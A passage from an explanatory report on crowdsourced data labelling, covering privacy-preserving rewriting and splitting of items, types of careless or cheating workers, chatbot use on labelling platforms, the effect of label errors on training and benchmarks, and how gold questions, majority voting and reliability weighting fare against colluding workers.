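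The number ε (epsilon), or privacy budget, limits how much more likely one original can be than another to produce the same output. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. Ignoring δ, at ε = 0 every original is equally likely to produce a given output, so the output reveals nothing about the original. At ε = 1, one original can be at most 2.7 times as likely as another to produce it, and at ε = 10, about 22,000 times. A lower ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which damages the text.

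Mouhammad, Daxenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing on Sensitive Data with Privacy-Preserving Text Rewriting*, tested how well crowd workers could label such text. They used requests for flight information, commands to a voice assistant, and titles of hotel reviews, all under 200 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether each flight request asked for a fare, whether each command asked to add a song to a playlist, and whether each review title was positive. Five workers labelled each text, and a program combined their answers using an estimate of each worker's reliability.

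The rewriting program compressed each sentence into a list of numbers, added random noise to the numbers, and turned the result back into a sentence. Mouhammad and colleagues compared rewriting alone with ordinary redaction and with redaction followed by rewriting. The table gives the F1 score of the workers' combined labels against the known correct labels.

| Text shown to workers | Flight requests | Voice commands | Hotel review titles |
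|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers removed | 0.949 | 0.991 | 0.932 |
| Rewritten, ε = 10,000 | 0.549 | 0.935 | 0.698 |
| Identifiers removed, then rewritten, ε = 10,000 | 0.377 | 0.828 | 0.588 |

Redaction gave the best labels on every dataset. The rewriting program tends to replace rare words, so it did the least damage to the voice commands, where common words such as "add" and "playlist" usually survived. In the flight requests, it removed more than half of the words that showed what the customer wanted, such as "fare" and "price". A simple program that looked only for those words scored 0.881 on the flight requests, while workers scored 0.549 on the rewritten text.

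With ε lowered to 3,333 and three workers per item, F1 fell to 0.229 for flight requests, 0.519 for voice commands and 0.426 for review titles. Mouhammad and colleagues then tried giving workers three different rewritings of each item, hoping the noise would cancel out. Their best method of combining the answers, which accepted a "yes" from any single worker, raised the scores to 0.448, 0.799 and 0.638. A single rewriting at ε = 10,000, also with three workers, still did better on every dataset. Privacy budgets add up when a requester releases several versions of the same text, so three versions at 3,333 gave about the same formal protection as one at 10,000, but took more work and produced worse labels.

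At ε = 10,000, that protection was close to nothing. The guarantee lets one original text be e^10,000 times as likely as another to produce the output, a number with more than 4,300 digits. Mouhammad and colleagues chose this value because it was the lowest they found that left the text usable at all, and they acknowledge that it may not give enough privacy in most situations. They still argue that rewriting protects people better than redaction because it changed far more words. This is a reasonable observation about their data, but it does not follow from the mathematical guarantee.

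Redaction comes with no guarantee, because nobody knows what the software has missed without checking every text. In the experiment, it hid Indianapolis in "what flights from indianapolis to memphis" but left Memphis visible. It left 48.1 per cent of the voice commands and 36.3 per cent of the review titles unchanged. Mouhammad and colleagues count all of these as failures, which seems too harsh, since some of them probably contained nothing personal, but the requester would have to read them to find out which.

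Other rewriting programs add noise to each word separately, so their values of ε are not directly comparable. *DP-MLM* (2024) includes a shopping review rewritten at ε = 25 per word, in which "No complaints" became "No tragedies" and "going on holiday" became "went in England". When Li and colleagues ran the same program on their 53 interviews at ε = 10, the attackers identified nobody, but none of the useful information survived. At ε = 140, the attackers identified 4 to 10 people, and 59 per cent of the useful information survived. AURA did better on both measures against all three attackers, but without a formal guarantee.

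*On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) notes that the damage also tends to be worse in longer documents. One response is to rewrite less. In tests on clinical text, *DP-IPI* (2026) rewrote only the non-medical details that might identify a patient, and achieved similar measured protection with far fewer changes. The formal guarantee then covers only the passages the software rewrites, so this method can also fail by missing identifying details.

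### Splitting an item between workers

A requester can also leave the content as it is and show each worker only part of it. Kajino and colleagues studied this for a task in which workers mark people's heads in photographs. The software chooses the small area that needs a label and cuts out several larger windows around it. Each window overlaps its neighbour by half, so a head cut in two by one window is likely to be whole in another. Different workers label the windows, and the requester combines their answers.

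Showing workers only a small window of each item works best when they need little of the item to answer but would need most of it to learn the sensitive information. A worker can recognize a head in a small window of a photograph, but would usually need to see much of the photograph to tell where the person is and what they are doing. A worker can also transcribe a few words of a recorded meeting without learning what the meeting was about. Larger windows give better labels but reveal more. Kajino and colleagues found that the method could balance label quality and confidentiality, and they suggest using a test dataset to choose the window size.

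Receipts are a good candidate for splitting because a worker can type out one line without seeing the others. Pei, Likhtenshteyn and Yue (2023), in *A Tale of Two Communities*, found that receipt transcription made up 15.1 per cent of the tasks available on Mechanical Turk at the time of their study, several years after Expensify's receipts appeared there. A pharmacy receipt can connect a customer's name or membership number with a medicine. Of the 102 workers they surveyed, 44.1 per cent transcribed receipts containing sensitive information at least once a month, and only 11.8 per cent would have been comfortable with other workers transcribing such receipts of their own. In a separate survey of 108 app users, 80 per cent of those who used receipt-scanning apps and 92 per cent of those who did not had strong concerns about anonymous people seeing this information. The surveys show that people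 want protection, but they do not test how well splitting would provide it.

Suppose that a group of workers who do 5 per cent of the work secretly pool everything they see. If the requester shows each whole receipt to one worker, the group sees 5 per cent of the receipts, or 500 out of 10,000. If the requester instead cuts each receipt in two and assigns the halves independently, the group sees both halves of 0.25 per cent of the receipts (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 out of 10,000. With three pieces, it would see all three for about one receipt in 8,000.

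The calculation assumes that neither half is harmful alone, but the group also sees exactly one half of another 950 receipts (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent). Suppose the top half shows the customer's name and the address of a fertility clinic's pharmacy, and the bottom half lists the medicines. Anyone who sees the top half can guess what kind of medicines the bottom half lists, so the group learns the secret for 5 per cent of customers, the same share as if the requester had not split the receipts. If either half alone gave the secret away, the group would learn it for 9.75 per cent of customers, almost twice as many as without splitting.

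Where the requester cuts the text therefore matters more than the number of pieces. In Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, the first of eight answers, where interviewees described their work, contained nearly half of the personal details. Cutting such an interview in half would give one worker most of the details that identify the speaker.

The assignments also have to be independent. A worker who takes many tasks may receive both halves of the same receipt unless the requester prevents it, and a shared receipt number makes them easy to match. Assigning each half to several workers gives the group more chances to see it.

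### Progressive filtering

Someone has to know where an image's sensitive parts are before the image can be cut safely or those parts covered. Software often fails to find them. *CrowdMask* (Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) examined photographs that blind people had sent to VizWiz, an app whose users ask strangers questions about what is in front of them. About 7 per cent of 47,005 images contained a face, a name, an address or something else that could identify a person. In a sample with 126 faces, a leading automatic detector of the time found only 47.

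CrowdMask uses crowd workers to find the sensitive parts of an image without showing any of them the whole image. It relies on people being able to recognise a face from a piece too small to show whose it is. In a preliminary test, every worker who saw half or a fifth of a face knew it was a face. About 60 per cent of workers who saw a whole face could pick out the same person from six photographs, but only 13 per cent could after seeing one of three pieces of it, which is no better than guessing.

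The system first cuts the image into 16 small pieces and asks three workers questions about each one, such as whether it contains sensitive information. If enough of them agree that it does, the software covers that piece. New workers then see the image in 6 larger pieces, and finally in 3 even larger ones, with the earlier masks in place. A name badge may be readable in a small piece, so the software covers it in the first round. A face may be recognisable as a face only in a larger piece, and by then the badge is hidden. The masked image then goes to the workers who label it.

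*Preserving Privacy in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Gordon and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier version of the system with an optional extra step. Workers would first see a blurred copy of each piece and cover anything that looked sensitive. They would see the sharp copy only if they found nothing sensitive in the blurred one.

In 24 runs on four images, CrowdMask covered 94.8 per cent of the sensitive areas when it required half of the workers to agree, compared with 62.0 per cent using the small pieces alone. Precision was only 38.2 per cent, so most of what it covered was harmless. Requiring 80 per cent agreement raised precision to 52.9 per cent but cut coverage of the sensitive areas to 66.5 per cent. In a small test with three masked images, 90 per cent of workers could still answer the original question, such as how many pieces of paper a man was holding. Masking would probably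 do more harm to tasks that need fine detail across the whole image.

The method is expensive. Kaur and colleagues put the cost at $3.25 per image, but 25 pieces at their average price of 15 cents would cost $3.75, or $11.25 if three workers were paid for each piece. That may be worthwhile for a blind person's bank letter, but hardly for a million training photographs that would otherwise cost a few cents each to label.

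Workers can also infer some of what is hidden from them. When Kaur and colleagues asked them to predict whether the hidden areas next to a piece were sensitive, their combined predictions had precision of 94.8 per cent and recall of 92.5 per cent on ten test images. CrowdMask uses these predictions to cover some areas without showing them to anyone, but the same ability helps a curious worker guess what a mask or a missing half conceals. The filtering itself can also expose sensitive content. When Lasecki, Gordon and colleagues asked workers to describe each piece in a word or two, a couple of workers typed out the credit card numbers they could see.

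## Careless work and the errors it leaves

A worker who sees only harmless data can still label it wrongly. A wrong label has the same effect on a training set whatever the reason for it, but a requester who knows the reason can better predict and prevent other errors. For example, clearer instructions help a worker who misunderstood the task, but not one who never reads them.

### Why workers give wrong answers

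Careless work means answering without the attention the task needs, such as clicking through photographs without looking at them. An honest mistake comes from a worker who tried but misread an instruction or did not know the answer. Genuine disagreement arises when attentive people answer differently because the item has no single right answer, such as whether a joke is offensive. Cheating for pay means deceiving the requester to collect the reward, perhaps by typing nonsense that looks like an answer. Sabotage means giving a wrong answer because it is wrong, and it becomes poisoning when the aim is to change what a model does.

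The same person can be careless on some tasks and sabotage others. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had rated chatbot answers for several AI companies said they either paid "zero attention" and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The company sees only the clicks, not whether they were careless or deliberate.

A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer is harder to classify, especially if the answer is right. A correct label for the object in a photograph is just as useful if it came from a chatbot. Pasting it in is cheating if the rules forbid it. Mechanical Turk required workers to use their own judgement, and Prolific tells participants not to use chatbots unless the researcher allows it, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. The worker is careless if they don't check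 the answer before submitting it.

A requester pays for a preference label to learn which answer a person prefers, so a label from a chatbot is a false report even if most people would have made the same choice.

Disagreement is also hard to separate from error, because both produce conflicting labels. In an experiment for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers labelled texts from earlier studies, half of them easy and half difficult. The workers disagreed more on the ambiguous texts, as attentive people would. But on both easy and difficult tasks, they agreed with the other human annotators consistently less than those annotators agreed with one another. Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the conflict, and the rest probably came from lower skill or less effort.

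### Five types of worker

For *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2015), Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues paid 1,000 workers on the Crowdflower marketplace 20 cents each to answer 34 questions about themselves and their recent tasks. Of these, 432 failed at least one of two simple test questions, and only 335 answered everything properly. Five experts sorted the other 665 workers into types.

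| Type | What the worker does | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fast deceiver | Enters anything in order to finish quickly | Typed "adasd", or pasted the survey's title into several answer boxes |
| Rule breaker | Ignores an instruction about the answer | Gave fewer than the five keywords requested |
| Smart deceiver | Gives meaningless answers that satisfy automatic checks | Entered "one, two, three" as keywords |
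| Ineligible worker | Takes a task without meeting its conditions | Wrote "this is my first task" in a survey for people who had completed at least five |
| Gold standard prey | Gives usable answers but fails a test question | Slipped on a test question through inattention |

More than 70 per cent of the 665 workers were fast deceivers or rule breakers. About 13 per cent were smart deceivers, just over 6 per cent were gold standard preys and about 2.5 per cent were ineligible. Some belonged to two types.

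In the terms used above, both kinds of deceiver cheat for pay, most rule breakers are careless, and gold standard preys made an honest mistake or were briefly careless. None of the five types is a saboteur. Gadiraju and colleagues define malicious workers broadly, as people with ulterior motives who don't follow the instructions, and most of those they describe seem to have wanted only quick money.

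Their measure of "maliciousness" is the share of a worker's written answers that experts judged unacceptable. It does not measure motives, so someone who tried hard but had poor English could score badly. The experts also had to infer from the answers alone whether a worker meant to deceive.

The test questions caught many poor workers but missed others. Of the 568 workers who passed both questions, 233 still gave faulty answers elsewhere, and more than a fifth of those 233 were smart deceivers. The questions also flagged the gold standard preys, whose other answers the requester could have used.

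The survey probably overstates how common bad work was on Crowdflower, because Gadiraju and colleagues left some of the platform's quality controls off to observe such work. The results are more useful for showing when workers stop trying. Workers who had failed a test question gave fewer acceptable answers when a question took more effort. They did worse at describing a recent task or choosing keywords for it than at giving its title. Many began well and then lapsed. Among those whose second written answer was their first bad one, more than 95 per cent later gave at least one more bad answer.

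### Spam in Google's Bulba project

Commercial labelling companies have had the same trouble. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that was supposed to employ specialists in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports that between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text.

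The contractors joined through Remotasks and Outlier, which Scale AI owns. A former manager who reviewed their work told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever" and that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. Scale AI's staff once assigned 800 spammers to this manager's team, and there were too few reviewers to catch them. Many spammers still got paid. Some of those the company removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

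Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. In memos, the company told staff to turn away or remove contractors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would also have excluded honest workers. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect chatbot writing.

Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Landymore gives no figure for how much of the work was spam, and it is unclear whether the spam affected a Google model.

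Google was paying for experts from a managed supplier, but if the former contractors are right, it got something close to a public crowd. Scale AI had an account for each contractor but did not know whether they had the right degree or whether it had already removed them under another name. A labelling company protects data quality only if it checks the people it hires and the work they submit.

### How many workers use chatbots

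Chatbots let workers submit fluent text with little effort. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how many Mechanical Turk workers were using them. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to recognise chatbot text, using 128 summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT had written.

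The researchers had 46 summaries after removing duplicates. The classifier rated 21 of them (46 per cent) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33 per cent) as at least 98 per cent likely to be. These results are the source of the widely quoted estimate of 33 to 46 per cent. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error extend from 20 to 61 per cent. Keystroke records partly support the classifier, which labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

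In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific and again estimated that about a third had used a chatbot (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Across this and a larger experiment, the apparently synthetic summaries kept 40 per cent of the essential keywords, compared with 31 per cent for the human summaries, but were much more similar to one another. The researchers warn against treating all chatbot use as cheating, because it may improve some kinds of work.

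Both studies used a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so they are weak evidence about quicker jobs such as labelling a photograph. Two years later, for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) posted the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted using AI. The flagged participants, 4 of 50 on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk, all had approval rates above 98 per cent.

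*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a similar figure for Prolific from a much larger sample. In three studies there, the researchers compared each participant's keystrokes with the final text to see whether the person could have typed it.

| Study | When and where | Who took part | Sign of chatbot use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023, Mechanical Turk | 44 workers, 46 summaries | Classifier | 33–46% |
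| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023, Prolific | 168 workers | Classifier | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025, Prolific | 928 participants | Text that the keystrokes could not have produced | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Prolific | 50 participants | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Mechanical Turk | 49 participants | Copying and pasting, or admission | 83.7% |

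The tasks and methods were different, so these figures do not show that chatbot use on Prolific fell between 2023 and 2025. None of the researchers knew for certain who had used a chatbot. Looser measures give much higher numbers. In a Prolific pilot study for *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but people also do that for reasons other than using a chatbot.

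The Mechanical Turk result probably reflects inattention as well as chatbot use. Only 67 per cent of the people Xu and Malkin flagged across both platforms passed a simple reading question, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Leading chatbots all answered the question correctly, so the flagged participants may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Disabling copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk did not prevent careless work, as 29 per cent of that group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

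Fully automated workers seem to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* describes a test with 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. Software agents made up 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent elsewhere, and most of them looked more like old-fashioned bots than chatbots. Human answers were better on platforms that recruit their own panel than on marketplaces that pass on respondents from many suppliers, and this difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. Researchers usually don't know who the participants are on either kind of platform, so how a platform recruits people seems to matter more than whether the requester knows their names.

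Identified contractors also use chatbots. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that colleagues lose their jobs for it "all the time", and one showed him what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of his sources, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. According to an internal document, reviewers should not use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and should look instead at the overall pattern of a contractor's work. Without an estimate of how many contractors use chatbots, nobody can compare their rate with Prolific's.

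Most of this evidence concerns written answers. A class or preference label is a single click, so it has no writing style for a detector to examine, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. A worker can also read a chatbot's answer in another window and click the matching label without pasting anything. Chatbots could account for a smaller share of these labels than the figures above, because clicking takes little effort anyway, or a larger share, because cheating is harder to detect.

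### Why the pattern of errors matters

Suppose that a requester collects many labels for photographs of the same kind of object, with *K* classes to choose from, and that a share *e* of the labels is wrong. The true class receives a share 1 − *e*. If the errors fall evenly on the other classes, each of them receives *e*/(*K* − 1). The true class is still the most common label as long as

1 − *e* > *e*/(*K* − 1), which is the same as *e* < (*K* − 1)/*K*

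If there are ten classes and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, the true class remains the most common label until the error rate reaches 90 per cent. At an error rate of 80 per cent, the true class has 20 per cent of the labels and each wrong class has about 9 per cent. If all the errors go to one wrong class, the limit is 50 per cent for any number of classes. At an 80 per cent error rate, wrong labels would then outnumber correct ones by four to one.

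Workers who click at random cannot push the error rate past the first limit on their own, because on average they are right once in every *K* clicks. Their answers still cost money. If half of all labels are random and the rest are correct, the random ones halve the true class's lead over each rival. The requester needs roughly four times as many labels to be equally sure of the result, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the lead.

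Preference labels leave less room for error. With only two options, every error goes to the same wrong answer, so the limit is always 50 per cent. If attentive raters choose the better answer 80 per cent of the time, but a fifth of all ratings are random, the better answer's share falls to 74 per cent. If that fifth always goes to the worse answer instead, the share falls to 64 per cent, so deliberately choosing the worse answer does more than twice as much damage as choosing at random. The contractor who spoke to Cox doubted that their choices made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is probably right for one person.

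Careless errors can be systematic. A worker who always clicks the first option gives every mislabelled item the same wrong label. An ambiguous instruction can lead many honest workers to make the same mistake. Suppose 200 of 10,000 street photographs show a wheelchair user, and everyone labels these people "cyclist" because the instructions mention wheels. The overall error rate is only 2 per cent, but every label for a wheelchair user is wrong, and a model trained on the photographs would learn to classify wheelchair users as cyclists rather than pedestrians.

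Chatbots also produce this kind of error. Workers who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote among them can't correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat such workers as if they were colluding, even though they may never have been in contact.

A similar thing can happen with the requester's approval. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on the effect of showing workers a chatbot's suggested label before they choose their own. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and they accepted so many that the overall distribution of labels moved towards the chatbot's. The tasks were subjective, so many of the changed labels were not clearly wrong, but they were less informative about what people think.

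### Training on wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how much random error a neural network can tolerate. For every correctly labelled image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 images with random labels. The trained network still recognised more than 90 per cent of the digits in a correctly labelled test set.

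This result fits the arithmetic above. Random labels are right a tenth of the time, so out of every 101 labels, about 11 were for the true digit and about 10 were for each other digit. About 89 per cent of the labels were wrong, just under the limit of 90 per cent. The network had enough examples to learn from this small difference.

Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels to a fixed number of correct ones. This made training easier than it would be for a requester with a fixed budget, who gets fewer correct labels as the error rate rises. They found that noisier data required a larger training set. Their results also held when the errors were moderately biased towards classes that are easy to confuse.

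Errors by real workers were harder to deal with. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18 per cent of the time. Taking the majority's answer reduced this to 9 per cent. They also made a "worst" set, which used a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, and 40 per cent of its labels were wrong.

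A standard network classified about 93 per cent of test images correctly when trained on the original labels, 88 per cent when trained on the majority labels, and 78 per cent when trained on the worst set. The label error rates were all far below the theoretical limit for ten classes, so meeting that limit does not guarantee an accurate model. The workers' mistakes were concentrated on particular images, such as a blurred cat that looks like a dog, and a network can learn such mistakes as if they were a real pattern.

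Better training methods recovered most of the loss. One of them, DivideMix, works because networks tend to learn consistent labels before they memorise odd ones. It treats labels that the network fits poorly as suspect and replaces them with the networks' predictions. DivideMix raised accuracy on the worst set to about 93 per cent. The method helps only when the network can identify odd labels from the rest of the data, so it would not help with the wheelchair users, whose labels are all wrong in the same way.

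### Errors in tests and rankings

Developers measure a model's accuracy by comparing its answers with the labels in a test set, so wrong labels can make a good model look bad. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Software first flagged labels that differed from a trained model's confident predictions. Mechanical Turk workers then checked the flagged items and confirmed that about half were wrong.

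Researchers studied ten datasets and found that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the test labels were wrong. In ImageNet, whose labels came from Mechanical Turk, they found 2,916 errors in the 50,000 validation images, or about 6 per cent. The true numbers are probably higher, because people checked only the labels that software had flagged. Anonymous crowds did not cause all of the errors, since some of the datasets got their labels in other ways, including one that used star ratings from shoppers' reviews.

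The errors could also change which model seemed best. ResNet-50, a larger image-recognition network, beat the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet's original labels, but the smaller network did better on the images whose labels the researchers had corrected. The larger one had probably learned the systematic mistakes in its training labels and been marked correct for repeating them on the test. A developer who relied on the original labels could therefore choose the wrong model for a task with many such images.

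Rankings based on public votes have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena, a website open to anyone, ranked chatbots by the votes of visitors, who compared answers from two unnamed chatbots and chose the better one. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) examined the effect of apathetic visitors, who vote without caring which answer is better, and adversarial ones, who want to promote a particular chatbot. It found that if 10 per cent of votes were poor-quality, a chatbot's rank could change by up to five places. The paper also considered sincere voters who disagree because a question is a matter of taste.

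Chatbots with nearly equal scores can change places after a small shift in the votes, so a move of five places may reflect only a small change in measured quality. The study also concerns evaluation, so it does not show that the same share of bad votes would make a chatbot trained on them noticeably worse.

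## Quality checks and what a coordinated group of workers can do to them

Requesters can test workers with questions whose answers are already known, admit only workers with a good record, ask several workers about the same item, and give more weight to answers from reliable workers. These checks work well against workers who give wrong answers independently, such as the careless workers and cheats in the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues. They work much less well when several workers agree on a wrong answer in advance, because the requester can mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

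### Gold questions and reputation

A gold question is an item whose answer the requester already knows. The requester mixes gold questions in with the other items so workers cannot tell which ones are tests. For example, a requester might hide ten gold questions in each worker's first batch and reject anyone who gets fewer than seven right.

If the task has two classes, such as whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, a worker who clicks at random has a 17 per cent chance of passing the gold-question test. An honest worker who is right 80 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance, so about one such worker in eight fails. Gold questions are more effective when there are more classes. With ten classes, a random clicker passes about once in 110,000 attempts.

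Gold questions need a known right answer. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) notes that gold questions make little sense for tasks such as translating a paragraph, where different answers can be equally good. Preference labels have a similar problem because the requester can test workers only on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

A gold question also tests workers only on the kind of item it contains. Suppose 2 per cent of the street photographs in a task show wheelchair users, and a saboteur mislabels only those. If the requester picks ten gold questions at random from the same photographs, there is an 82 per cent chance that none shows a wheelchair user. Even if one does, the saboteur gets the other nine right and passes.

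Reputation checks cover a worker's earlier jobs, usually through the approval rate, which is the share of past answers that requesters accepted. This rate reflects only the faults those requesters noticed, so it did not reveal the probable chatbot users whom Xu and Malkin flagged. A worker can also earn a good record through honest work and then misuse it on one job, and the record would show this only afterwards.

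### Redundancy and majority voting

A requester who uses redundancy also needs a rule for combining, or aggregating, the workers' answers. The simplest is a majority vote, which *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes as naive but still widely used.

Suppose three honest workers label a photograph and each is right 80 per cent of the time. All three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five workers, the figure is 94.2 per cent.

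This improvement depends on independent errors, meaning that one worker's mistake does not make another's more likely. Three workers who copy from the same chatbot are no more accurate together than one.

Majority voting can also fail when only a few workers know the answer. If each worker has a 40 per cent chance of being right on a difficult two-class item, adding workers lowers the chance that the majority is right, from 35 per cent with three workers to 32 per cent with five.

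### Weighting workers by reliability

If some workers are better than others, the requester can improve on a majority vote by giving the better ones more weight. But to measure how good the workers are, the requester needs the right answers, which the weighted vote is meant to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the answers and the workers' error rates together. They were working on errors in patient records, where the true answer was often unavailable.

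In the two-class version of their model, each worker *k* has two reliability scores. The first, α*ₖ*, is the probability that the worker answers "yes" when the correct answer is "yes". The second, β*ₖ*, is the probability that they answer "no" when the correct answer is "no". The model also includes *p*, the share of items whose correct answer is "yes".

For example, one excellent worker might label a photograph "pedestrian" while two mediocre workers label it "no pedestrian". Suppose both of the excellent worker's scores are 0.95, both scores of each mediocre worker are 0.6, and half of all photographs contain a pedestrian. The probability that there is a pedestrian and the workers give these labels is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076. The probability that there is no pedestrian and they give these labels is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. The chance that the photograph contains a pedestrian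 is therefore 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.009), or 89 per cent, although a majority vote would have labelled it "no pedestrian".

The scores are unknown at first, so the software can start with provisional answers from a majority vote and score each worker by how well their labels match them. It then recalculates the answers from the scores and the scores from the new answers, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. This procedure is called expectation maximisation (EM). For tasks with more than two classes, each worker has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true class. It can show, for instance, that a worker often labels dogs as cats but rarely the reverse.

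The model handles crude sabotage well. On a two-class task, a worker who is wrong 90 per cent of the time is as informative as one who is right 90 per cent of the time, because the model counts each of the first worker's answers as evidence for the opposite class.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers replaced the labels of up to half of the annotators in an existing dataset with random ones. Every method they tried withstood a few such annotators, and the advantage over a majority vote grew as they added more. Dawid and Skene's model generally did better with few random annotators, while item response models, which also estimate each item's difficulty, did better with many. The random annotators did not coordinate, so the test does not cover collusion.

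Ratings on a numerical scale need a different rule. One of the best known is Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data (CRH), from Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*. It alternates between two formulas. The first calculates the combined rating of an item as a weighted average of the workers' ratings:

combined rating = Σ (worker's weight × worker's rating) / Σ (worker's weight)

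The second calculates each worker's weight from how far their ratings are from the combined ones:

worker's weight = log (*D* / *d*)

Here *d* is the sum of the squared distances between that worker's ratings and the combined ratings, and *D* is the sum of *d* over all workers. Workers whose ratings are closer to the combined ratings get larger weights.

Suppose workers A, B and C rate how happy two texts sound, from −100 to 100. All three start with equal weights, so the combined ratings are plain averages, 30 for the first text and −20 for the second. The table shows how the second formula, using natural logarithms, turns these averages into new weights.

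| Worker | Text 1 | Text 2 | Squared distance from the averages | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −40 | 30² + 20² = 1,300 | log (5,200 / 1,300) = 1.39 |
| B | 50 | −30 | 20² + 10² = 500 | log (5,200 / 500) = 2.34 |
| C | −20 | 10 | 50² + 30² = 3,400 | log (5,200 / 3,400) = 0.42 |

With the new weights, the combined ratings become 46 and −29. These are closer to A's and B's ratings, so C loses more weight in the next round, and the combined ratings move to 53 and −33. C's share of the total weight falls from a third to 10 per cent after one round and to less than 1 per cent after two.

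This is what the requester wants if C is careless and A and B are honest. But the numbers would be the same if C were the only honest worker and A and B had agreed to submit false ratings. Both formulas measure agreement, which is evidence of accuracy only if the workers reached their answers separately.

### Collusion and Sybil accounts

The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes two ways accounts can coordinate: collusion, in which several people cooperate, and Sybil attacks, in which one person runs several accounts that appear to belong to different workers. Both have the same effect on a vote, but identity checks can make a Sybil attack harder without stopping real people from colluding.

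Fake accounts have been common on social networks. Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) note in *Social Turing Tests* that Facebook had said up to 83 million of its users might be fake. Some attackers hired crowd workers to create the accounts by hand, which got past tests designed to stop automated software. The Facebook figure may not carry over to labelling platforms, where opening an account often takes more effort. Mechanical Turk, for example, asked workers for taxpayer details.

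Suppose that 10 per cent of workers have agreed on the same wrong answer, everyone else is always right, and the requester assigns items at random. If a majority of three votes decides each label, the group needs at least two. It gets exactly two with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 per cent and all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.1 per cent, so it sets the wrong label on 2.8 per cent of items. With five votes per item, it needs at least three and succeeds on only 0.9 per cent.

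On a two-class task, an honest worker's mistake is also a vote for the colluders' answer. If 10 per cent of workers collude and the rest are right 80 per cent of the time, each vote has a 28 per cent chance of being wrong (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). The majority of three is then wrong for 19.1 per cent of items, compared with 10.4 per cent without colluders. The table compares these cases, and its last column shows the risk to confidentiality, again assuming that each worker who sees an item has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it.

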